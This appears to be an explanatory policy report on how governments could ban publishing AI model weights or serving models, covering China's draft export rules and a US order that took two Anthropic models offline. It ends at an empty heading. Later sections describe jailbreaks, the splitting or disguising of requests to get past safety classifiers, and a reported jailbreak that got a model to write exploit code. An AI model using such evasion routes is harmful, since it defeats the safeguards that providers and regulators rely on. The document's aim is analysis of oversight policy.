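# Blocking the release of open-weight and closed AI models: what a publication ban or a service ban would prevent

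## What does it mean to block the release of an AI model?

A company can release an AI model in two ways. It can publish the model as a file, which anyone can then copy and run, or it can keep the file and let people use the model over the internet. A government can block each kind of release with a different order. A publication ban forbids a developer from making the file public, or requires the developer to get permission first. A service ban forbids a provider from letting some or all people use a model that it runs.

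Both kinds of ban became practical questions in 2026. In June, a US order took offline two models from the American developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) announced a "fully open" model in the same week. In October, China drafted export rules that would restrict transfers of model files but not online access.

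### Weights and the machines that run them

The models at issue are neural networks, which consist of very many simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number, usually called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes, until they encode what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a long list of numbers, and anyone with the list and enough computing power can run the model.

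Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot's data sheet on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*. Lambda, a company that rents out computing power, says the file is about 1.56 terabytes, split into 96 pieces. At that size, a little over half a byte per weight, the model fits on an ordinary external hard disk.

Running the model is harder than storing it. Running a model, known as inference, means using its weights to calculate an output from an input. Language models do this one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, under 4% of the total, but the selection changes from token to token, so in practice the machine keeps all the weights in fast memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a free program for running models, reports that the model barely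 fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the B200 chips.

The computing power needed can range from a rack in a data centre to a desktop computer, depending on the model. A user can run Meta's Muse Spark Open on two linked Apple Mac Studio desktops, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Muse Glimmer, a much smaller Meta model, needs only a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card, according to The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

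### How a request travels

Most people who use an AI model never handle its weights. They use a chat website, a phone app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), while the model runs on someone else's computers. The company that runs the model for others is the host, whether or not it also developed the model.

To get an answer from Kimi K3, a customer's program sends a request over the internet to the host. The request contains the model's name, the conversation so far and a few settings, such as how much effort the model should put into reasoning. The host's server checks that the request comes from a valid account, and the host may also pass the text through a filter that blocks harmful inputs. The serving software then converts the conversation into tokens and adds special markers that separate the operator's instructions from the user's words and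 the results of any tools. In this step, vLLM treats whatever the user typed as ordinary content, so a user cannot forge a marker by typing it.

The chips holding the weights then calculate the next token, add it to the text and repeat. vLLM's engineers measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 chips, and 370 with a smaller helper model that predicts upcoming tokens. The server sorts the output into reasoning, answer text and requests to use tools, can filter it again, and sends it back. When the conversation continues, the customer's program sends the earlier messages along with the new one.

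The customer receives text, and the weights stay with the host. The host can also intervene each time the model runs, and this happens routinely. According to Hugging Face, when Moonshot tried 80 of its own coding tasks on OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol, a safeguard against cyber misuse blocked ten of them.

Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do all of this alone. vLLM starts Kimi K3 with one command, and, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out, an organisation can put its own internal API in front of the model. Having an API therefore does not make a model closed. A model is closed when its weights stay with the developer and its contracted hosts, and everyone else can only send requests to the model. It is open-weight when anyone may download the weights, whatever the licence says about their use.

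People download models from a repository, a site that stores model files. The best known is Hugging Face. A repository is different from a host, though one company can be both, and an open-weight model can have many hosts at once. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* lists Google Cloud, Amazon's SageMaker, Hugging Face and the Dutch company Nebius as places where customers can access that model.

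### From internal use to open download

There are several options between fully open and fully closed release. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described release as a gradient, and Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, some of which differ only in whether the developer also shares its training data and code. Five steps along this range matter for the two bans.

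The most limited way to use a model is internally, where only the developer's own staff and systems run it. Few examples are publicly known because developers don't have to announce the models they use only internally. One is an experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, when it had not been released.

The next step is access for selected partners. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public over cybersecurity concerns and offered to a restricted group through Project Glasswing. Partners send requests like any other customer, but they are few and chosen by the developer.

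With a public API, anyone who opens an account and accepts the terms can use the model. Claude Opus 4.8 is an example. Moonshot, a competitor of Anthropic, was able to run it through some of the same tests as Kimi K3 without having the weights. The line between partner access and a public API is blurry. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of finding and exploiting security holes. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data) without releasing the weights.

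Gated download is the first step at which the developer hands over the model file itself. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes it as letting identified actors download model components. The clearest case is an early one. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) recounts that Meta first had interested parties request the weights of its Llama model rather than simply putting them online. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still lists controlled download for approved users among the options a developer should consider, but prominent releases have mostly skipped this step.

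The last step is open download, as with Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open. Developers of such models usually withhold the training data and training code, so the label "open source", which newspapers often use, is usually wrong. The difference matters little for a ban, because publishing the weights alone is enough for others to run the model.

A model can occupy two of these steps at once. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 through its own API, and anyone may also download the weights. A model can also move from one step to another, and developers often plan for this. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a staged release in which a developer offers an API first, watches for dangerous features, and publishes the weights later if it is confident that the risk is minimal. Z.ai did roughly this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first,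 then Z.ai widened access and offered an API. It released the weights last, after two weeks of safety evaluation.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but, as Tse and colleagues write, nobody can retroactively close an open-weight model.

### The two orders

A publication ban lets a developer offer a model through a public API but forbids uploading its weights for download. It applies to the developer because, before release, normally no one else has the weights. The ban has to stop the first upload. A repository can remove the file later, but by then other people may have copies, which the ban was meant to prevent.

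There may be little time to block a release. In 2022, Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version became available. An order telling Stability AI not to publish the weights would not have applied to whoever leaked them.

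Which steps the order covers also depends on its wording. A ban on making weights "publicly available" would seem to allow gated downloads, since approved recipients are not the public, while a ban on transferring weights would prohibit them. Neither wording prevents a developer from running the model for its own staff.

A service ban covers the ongoing activity of running a model for others, and it applies to whoever does so. For a closed model, that means the developer and perhaps a few contracted cloud companies. For an open-weight model, it means every host that has obtained the model file, and the developer may not know who they all are.

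A government can impose a service ban before launch or years after it, because every new request needs the host's cooperation. The government can also narrow the ban to certain customers, countries or functions, widen it again, or lift it. Developers that host their own models already have the tools to carry out such a ban. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with the term "structured access" for an arrangement in which the developer offers a model through a controlled interface and so can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Zhang adds that such a developer can update its filters or shut the system down. A service ban legally compels a provider to cut off access, which companies already do for commercial reasons. AI Central observed that when Anthropic retired two older Claude models from its API, every application built on them had to move to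 another model or stop working.

Two orders and two kinds of model make four combinations.

| | Model meant to stay closed | Model meant to be open-weight, or already open |
|---|---|---|
| **Publication ban** | Changes nothing, since the developer had no plan to publish the weights | Keeps the weights unpublished if it comes before the first upload; the developer's API may go on running |
| **Service ban** | Cuts off outside users; the developer still has the weights | Closes hosted access; people who have downloaded the files still have them |

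The right-hand column depends on the date. During the two weeks in which Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, a publication ban would have meant that people could use the model only through a host. Once the weights were published, only a service ban could still have prevented anything, and it would have had to be addressed to every company offering the model as well as to Z.ai.

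## How would a government stop a developer from publishing weights?

A publication ban has to take effect before the first upload, so the government must do most of the work before then. It chooses which models to cover, defines what developers may not do, and decides whether they must register, apply for a licence or simply not publish. It also needs a way to check a model before the upload and a penalty for developers who publish anyway.

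China's draft of October 2026 has several of these parts. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The catalogue has two lists, according to CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translated an earlier edition. One list names technologies that nobody may export from China, and the other, which is much longer, names technologies whose export is restricted. A company needs a licence to export a restricted technology. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of the AI entries would be prohibited and 17 restricted.

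The catalogue deals with exports and doesn't mention a publication ban. But a file that anyone can download will leave the country, so a state that can refuse a licence to export weights can also stop a developer from publishing them.

### Choosing the models

Announcement 48 covers the core technology of any large model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The number of operations is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure, as does California's SB 53.

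Kimi K3 shows how this test can leave out a leading model. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as follows:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion weights per token, so by this estimate Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A model of the same size that used every weight for every token would reach that total after about 6 trillion. Chinese companies often choose the sparser design because they have fewer chips than American ones. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. On 20 October, ChinaTalk knew of no released Chinese model above the threshold, so the compute test alone would have covered none of them.

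The draft also covers any model with at least 2 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. Officials can check this easily, because anyone with the file can count them. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models that meet this threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. No model from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi or Z.ai had reached it, though ChinaTalk expects their next releases to do so. Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A fixed threshold would therefore cover more models every year unless the ministries raised it. Developers could also avoid it easily by keeping their models to 1.9 trillion parameters.

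Under the annex, a model can also fall under the draft if it ranks in the global top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms. According to ChinaTalk, a top-ten place for overall performance, specialised tasks, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency could be enough. A cheap and popular model could therefore qualify through usage alone. The annex does not name a ranking body, and rankings often differ.

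The ranking test also has a timing problem. Public rankings mostly compare models that people can already use, so officials may have no ranking to consult if a developer publishes the weights on launch day. They can wait for the results if the developer offers an API first. A model can also drop in the rankings while its developer waits for a licence, because a competitor has released a better one.

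None of these tests would reliably catch a small model built for one dangerous task. A model fine-tuned to write malicious code might need little compute, have few parameters and appear in no general ranking. Announcement 48 addresses this with separate entries based on what a system does. One would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and disguises malicious code, if it meets set performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another would require a licence for AI that helps find security holes, which both defenders and attackers use.

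Tested capability is the measure closest to the harm a government wants to prevent, but it is the hardest to apply. Someone has to run the tests, and a poor test can miss an ability that a skilled user would find. The results also come only after the developer has paid for the training. Compute and model size are cruder measures, but a developer can calculate both before training starts.

### The "important data" condition

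Accounts differ on how the size and ranking tests combine with the draft's condition on training data. The Straits Times reported that the restrictions would apply to models trained on "important data" that also had 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, a developer could train a huge model without such data and export it freely. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats the data condition as separate from the size and ranking tests.

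Shivam's reading matches Jincheng Tongda & Neal's account of the Chinese text. One restricted entry covers large models that provide services after training on China's important data. A separate entry covers the core technology of large models, and applies if a model reaches 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a leading rank. A model with 500 billion parameters could therefore need a licence because of its data, and a model with 2.8 trillion would need one even if its developer had used no important data.

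China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The data entry has two exclusions. The first covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The second applies if important data makes up at most 0.1% of the model's training data, has not substantially improved research and development in the core technology of its field, and is not reproduced in the model's output, and if the developer has taken the necessary security measures. The law firm warns that neither exclusion applies to the size, compute and ranking tests.

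Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class than "important data", would be on the prohibited list. Officials would find either condition difficult to check. They can count the weights in a file, but they can't easily tell from them whether 0.05% or 0.5% of the training data was "important data", so they would have to rely on the developer's records.

### Defining the forbidden act

China's Commerce Ministry told journalists that restricted technology is exported when it moves from inside China to somewhere outside it (IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Whether a model needs a licence can therefore depend on how a company offers it abroad.

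| How the company offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or other online service | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on a phone, computer or other device | Not a technology export |
| Weights on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Export; an automatic licence may be available |
| Weights handed to a foreign customer | Export; licence required |
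| New weights published for anyone to download | Export; automatic licence proposed |
| Technology already in the public domain | Outside the controls |

The exemption for online services depends on where the weights are. If Moonshot runs its model on servers in China, foreign customers receive text and Moonshot needs no technology export licence. To run the model in a data centre in Singapore, Moonshot first has to send the weights there. That counts as an export even if Moonshot owns the data centre and never gives anyone else access to the weights.

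The ministry's answer offered the service exemption only for models on the restricted list, not for prohibited technology such as a model trained on core data. For most models, the draft treats publication and online service separately, so a foreign customer could keep using a Chinese model online after the state had refused permission to publish it.

The exemption for devices is less clear because the ministry did not say how small or simplified a model must be to count as lightweight. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on the label. A developer might shrink a restricted model, or use distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), and install the result on laptops abroad. Some owners might then copy the weights. The ministry has yet to publish the details that would determine whether the exemption allows this.

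A Chinese company could also try to get around the rule by sending its weights to a subsidiary in Singapore and having the subsidiary upload them. The draft treats the transfer to Singapore as the export, whoever publishes the file afterwards. The interim registration rules also apply when a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of Chinese technology. ChinaTalk connects that provision with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The Chinese government had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, the government could treat a similar sale as an export control matter.

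An affiliate that trained its own model abroad, on foreign chips, would be a harder case because the finished weights would never have been in China. The government could still argue that the training methods came from China, since the draft covers training optimisation, source code and architecture design as well as weights. But it would then have to trace how knowledge moved between colleagues, which is much harder than tracing a file.

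### Registration, licence or refusal

Registration is the mildest requirement, and it already applies in China. Since 16 October, exporters of any technology on the proposed list have had to register on a Commerce Ministry website before exporting it. They must also register exports they had begun but not completed, and the requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and letting control of it pass to a foreign entity. The ministry can add other cases.

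Licensing weights to a foreign customer is plainly on that list, but free publication is not. The registration form does have a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-source releases. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, describes the range of activities requiring registration as still unsettled.

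At least two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered by 22 October and gone on to open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a Chinese state broadcaster's social media account, as reported in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration took at most six days. DeepSeek's registration is a little surprising, since ChinaTalk counted no DeepSeek model above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek may have registered because of a high ranking, or because it was exporting something else on the list, such as technology for running models faster. It may also have been cautious, because exporters have to judge for themselves whether the duty applies to them.

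The government learns from registration what is about to leave the country, and a licence requirement allows it to refuse the export. Under the draft, however, it would hardly use that power against open-weight releases. The ministry proposed automatic licences for open-source AI technology and described the process in a phrase that means roughly "file and export". It said it wants to encourage open-source development while keeping dangerous technology under control.

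A developer could publish weights to the whole world more easily than it could sell them to one foreign bank, because the sale would need an ordinary licence while the public release would get an automatic one. This makes little sense as a way to keep the weights out of foreign hands, but more sense if the government mainly wants to protect what developers still keep private. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models largely as protection of intellectual property.

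Even with an automatic licence, the draft would require a developer to file with the ministry before uploading a model. At present a developer can upload one without telling the government first. The ministry could later slow the licensing procedure down or attach conditions to it. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reported that officials' talks since June had ranged from light registration for basic tools to the stricter option of keeping the most capable future models inside China.

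A government that announces a licence requirement in advance also gives developers a reason to publish early. Because the draft does not cover technology that is already public, ChinaTalk expects some companies to rush to release models before the rule becomes final. Interim registration gives the ministry notice of these releases but no general power to refuse them.

The ministries took comments until 15 November. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a note by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is dated 3 December and still describes a proposal. This suggests that the final rules had not appeared by then, but the evidence is weak because a law firm's note can omit recent developments. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's note, dated 17 November, covers only documents published up to 17 October. Until the ministries adopt a final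 version, registration applies and the proposed licences and prohibitions do not.

### Kimi K3 as an example

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size limit. That puts its core technology on the restricted list, even though the model falls below the compute threshold on the available estimates. It would probably qualify by ranking too. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that it led a major coding leaderboard at its release, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If Moonshot had built a version with 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid the size limit, the ranking test might still have covered it.

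The draft would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and published the weights that month, well before the announcement, so they are in the public domain. Unpublished material, such as Moonshot's training code or intermediate versions of the model, could still need a licence.

If the revised catalogue had been in force in July, Moonshot could still have opened its API to foreign customers on 16 July, from servers in China, without an export licence. To publish the weights, it would have had to file for an automatic licence, but by the ministry's description it could have uploaded them almost at once. It would have needed an ordinary licence to give a foreign cloud company an early copy to prepare for the launch, because the weights were not yet public.

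If the ministry refuses the licence to publish, foreign customers could still use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's API, but they could not run it themselves, and no other foreign host could offer it. Moonshot would face the same licensing question with each new version, because fine-tuning produces new weights, and these would not obviously be in the public domain just because the old ones are public.

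### Checking before the upload

A developer can publish weights from its own office, whereas an exporter of metal has to get it past customs. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take about three and a half hours to upload at one gigabit per second. An official who learned of the upload when it started would have that long to react, and some users might download the first parts before the upload finished.

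The checks therefore have to come earlier. Under China's interim system, exporters classify their own technology. A stricter government could ask for the parameter count, records of computing time and a description of the training data, then compare them with bills from data centres. It could also require the developer to hand over the finished model for testing. The testers would need the weights, or at least a version without the host's filters, because people who download a model can run it without them.

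Staged publication, which Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3, gives testers more time. A government could make it compulsory and decide whether the developer may publish the weights after a fixed period of API access. It could also record a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, so that anyone could later check whether the developer had published that version.

The wait is itself risky because a model in limited release can leak, as Stable Diffusion did in 2022. The more partners and hosts hold the weights in the meantime, the more people could publish them. To prevent leaks, a government would have to regulate security at the developer and its partners as well as the release itself.

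### Punishing a breach

A penalty cannot recover weights once they are published, so its purpose is to deter the next developer. A fine based on the income from a breach would be small, because a developer earns nothing directly from a free download. A fine based on the company's total revenue, a loss of government contracts or personal liability for its managers would be a stronger deterrent.

These measures all work best against large companies with offices, staff and customers in the country. They do much less to deter an employee who leaks the weights anonymously, or a small group that has already moved abroad. Licensing and registration have the same limit, since both depend on the developer wanting to keep doing business under the government's authority. Most companies able to train a leading model fit that description, which is why a publication ban could work at all.

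### The American precedents

The US government considered restrictions on publishing weights before China did. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. The report set out three approaches: restrict the availability of weights, keep evaluating the risks and build the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. The NTIA chose continued evaluation. It considered how much releasing weights would add to the risks from closed models and other existing technology, and did not think the evidence justified restrictions at that time. It left open restricting weights later if the evidence changed.

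In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export control office went further with a rule that created a new category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The threshold was again 10^26 operations, and published weights were exempt. An American company would have needed permission to send unpublished weights to many foreign customers, but not to publish the same weights online. The rule therefore could not have worked as a publication ban, because it covered only weights that developers were already keeping secret.

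Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, and the Trump administration abandoned it that same month. The Chinese think tank 赛迪智库 translated the rule's main contents in *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), hoping they would help Chinese government departments. China's Commerce Ministry later said that it had consulted international practice for Announcement 48, which has the same compute threshold as the rule.

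The American rule exempted published weights, but the Chinese draft exempts only technology that is already public. A developer that wants to publish something new and restricted would need a licence, even if it received one automatically. The Chinese government could turn that requirement into a publication ban by ending the automatic approvals. To do the same, the US government would have had to remove the exemption from its rule, and would probably have faced a constitutional challenge over free speech.

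### Developers that hold back on their own

Some Chinese developers have limited their releases without a ban. Alibaba, for example, released its flagship Qwen model without weights, which has the same immediate effect as a publication ban on that model. Alibaba has a commercial reason to withhold the weights, because other hosts then cannot compete with it by selling access to the model.

Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' cyber abilities before release. This lets a developer publish weights while withholding a particular skill, and a government could make the same step a condition of a licence. It would then need to test whether the skill was gone and whether users could restore it by fine-tuning. DeepSeek, whose business depends on open-weight models, issued a risk policy on 3 December 2026. Outsiders can hold the company to a written policy, although the company can usually rewrite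 it.

According to ChinaTalk, openness has won Chinese companies trust, brand recognition and users around the world, at the expense of revenue. A company that voluntarily stops publishing may lose those users to a competitor that continues, and it can resume whenever competition makes that attractive. A publication ban would also apply to its domestic competitors, so none of them could gain from publishing first, though developers in other countries still could.

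## How would a government stop a provider from offering a model as a service?

A service ban is easier to carry out than a publication ban because every request goes through a host, and an official can check compliance by sending a request. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter late one afternoon, and the company took its two newest models offline before midnight. The department had ordered less than a complete shutdown, but Anthropic didn't know enough about its users to apply the narrower restriction.

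### What the provider has to switch off

People can reach a hosted model by several routes, and the provider has to close each one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the routes to Claude Fable 5, which include the company's API, the Claude.ai website and two applications, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The model is also available through Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, cloud services that sell access to models from several developers. Customers of these services usually have an account with the cloud company, so the developer may not know who they are. If the cloud company runs the model on its own servers, the developer may need its help to switch the model off. A government can avoid doubt by addressing the order to both companies.

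Some resellers only pass requests along. Vercel, an American web-hosting company, runs an AI Gateway that forwards customers' requests to many models. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told customers that it had cut off everyone's access to the model and did not know whether access would return. A reseller's cooperation hardly matters in a complete shutdown, since the requests it forwards will fail anyway. It matters a great deal if the order covers only some users, because the developer sees the reseller's account but not the reseller's customers.

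Customers also build models into their own software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for the banned models in internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. Some software automatically switches to a developer's latest model, so a company could be using a banned model that no one there chose.

The provider closes its own staff's accounts last, if the order covers them. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it also restricted some of the company's internal use.

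### Five kinds of service ban

A government can apply a service ban to everyone or try to be more selective, but more selective orders generally require the provider to know more.

| What the order cuts off | What the provider must know | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Nothing about individual users | They can't at that provider, unless a host keeps the model running |
| One territory | Where each user is | They connect or buy access through another country |
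| One class of person | Each user's nationality or legal status | They use the account of someone who is allowed |
| Every customer not individually approved | Whether the customer is on the list | They work through an approved organisation |
| One function, such as advanced cyber work | What each request is for | They disguise the task or split it up |

An order that bars a provider from serving a model to anyone is the simplest to obey. The provider sets its servers to reject requests for the model, and every user gets an error message. But the order cuts off harmless users as well as dangerous ones.

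A provider can block one territory by checking the internet address of each request, which usually shows the country. But a user can get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through a server elsewhere. The provider can compare the address with the customer's phone number and payment details, which are harder to fake. A company in the banned territory could still buy access through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller. Location checks are therefore much better at stopping casual users than at stopping well-funded organisations, which may be the government's main concern.

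Even a user who gets through briefly can keep the model's answers after a later ban. Those answers can be used to train another model, a process known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned of foreign laboratories, such as DeepSeek, extracting its models' abilities this way.

Nationality is harder to check than location. In US export law, a "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, as well as any organisation not incorporated there. A French engineer on a temporary work visa in San Francisco is a foreign person, but her internet address looks the same as that of an American colleague in the same office. The provider would have to ask each user for a passport or residence permit, check that it was genuine, and make sure the same person was using the account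 afterwards.

Business customers make this even harder. A company may use one API account for requests from hundreds of employees, or from its own customers. The provider can see that the company is American but not who typed a particular question. It would have to rely on the company to check who is using the model, and the company might have to redesign its tools to block some employees from using it.

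An approved-customer list is much easier for the provider to apply. The government decides in advance who may use the model, and the provider rejects everyone else. The government still has to specify whether the list covers an approved company's foreign staff, contractors and subsidiaries. Someone at an approved organisation could also share access with an outsider or have their password stolen. The list also excludes nearly everyone at first, including people nobody has reason to suspect.

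An order against one function lets everyone keep using the model but requires the provider to block certain requests. The provider doesn't need to identify users, but it has to judge the purpose of every request. Anthropic and OpenAI do this partly with classifiers, automated systems that check conversations for forbidden tasks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that in higher-risk cases its system pauses an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withholds the answer if it breaks the rules. Repeated warnings can lead to a review of the whole account.

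Attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing. A person who asks it to find flaws in a program may want to repair the program or break into it. Anthropic sets its classifiers with what it calls a safety margin, so they block many requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin stops more attackers but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

Users try to get past such a block by disguising their purpose or splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, according to *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026). Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days for this reason. Even a ban that targets only a function therefore pushes the provider to keep records on its users.

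A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Anthropic had found none for Fable 5 by the end of June but expected that someone would eventually find one. A government that bans one function therefore has to decide how many safeguard failures it will tolerate.

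### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic had blocked it from advanced cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter said that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever located, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

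The letter combined two of the five kinds of ban, one by territory (everywhere outside the United States) and one by class of person (foreigners inside the country). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order only in terms of foreign nationals, and noted that it applied to the company's own foreign employees. Under the letter's wording, an American using Fable 5 on holiday in Spain might also have needed a licence. Only American citizens, permanent residents and companies within the United States were clearly unaffected.

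Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. It later said that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But a complete shutdown avoided the risk that a foreigner's request would slip through and put Anthropic in breach.

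With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have kept some American customers online, starting with organisations that could vouch for their staff. Doing the same for Claude.ai would have been much harder, because members of the public open their own accounts there. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even if 99% of them could have proved their nationality within a day, Anthropic would still have had millions of unverified users.

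The shutdown took less than five hours. Willison (2026), a software developer, still had access to Fable 5 at 9:01 pm and then ran a program that sent the model a greeting through the API about once a minute. The last reply came shortly before 9:58 pm. The next request, a minute later, returned an error message with a recommendation to use the older Claude Opus 4.8. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the letter. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available.

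### The disputed jailbreak

Lutnick gave a legal reason for the order but little explanation. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The letter did not describe any such use or say what had changed in the three days since the release.

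Anthropic believed that the cause was a jailbreak of Fable 5. It said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that the jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

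Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, a foreign spy would have gained almost nothing from the jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in this result because its newest product was offline, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could repeat the test.

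Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Both accounts could be true. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. Officials could reasonably worry about a small hole in those safeguards even without knowing whether anyone could make it bigger.

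Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It objected to withdrawing a product over a narrow jailbreak because, it argued, every developer's safeguards have them, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. This seems right, but a government could agree and still treat models with unusually strong cyber abilities more strictly.

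On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, what would have to happen before it lifted the order, and who would decide. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control office, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none had needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

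Skipping that review probably helped the government act quickly. It also left Anthropic with an order that had no end date and no published conditions for lifting it, so the company had to find out in negotiations what would satisfy officials.

### How the models came back

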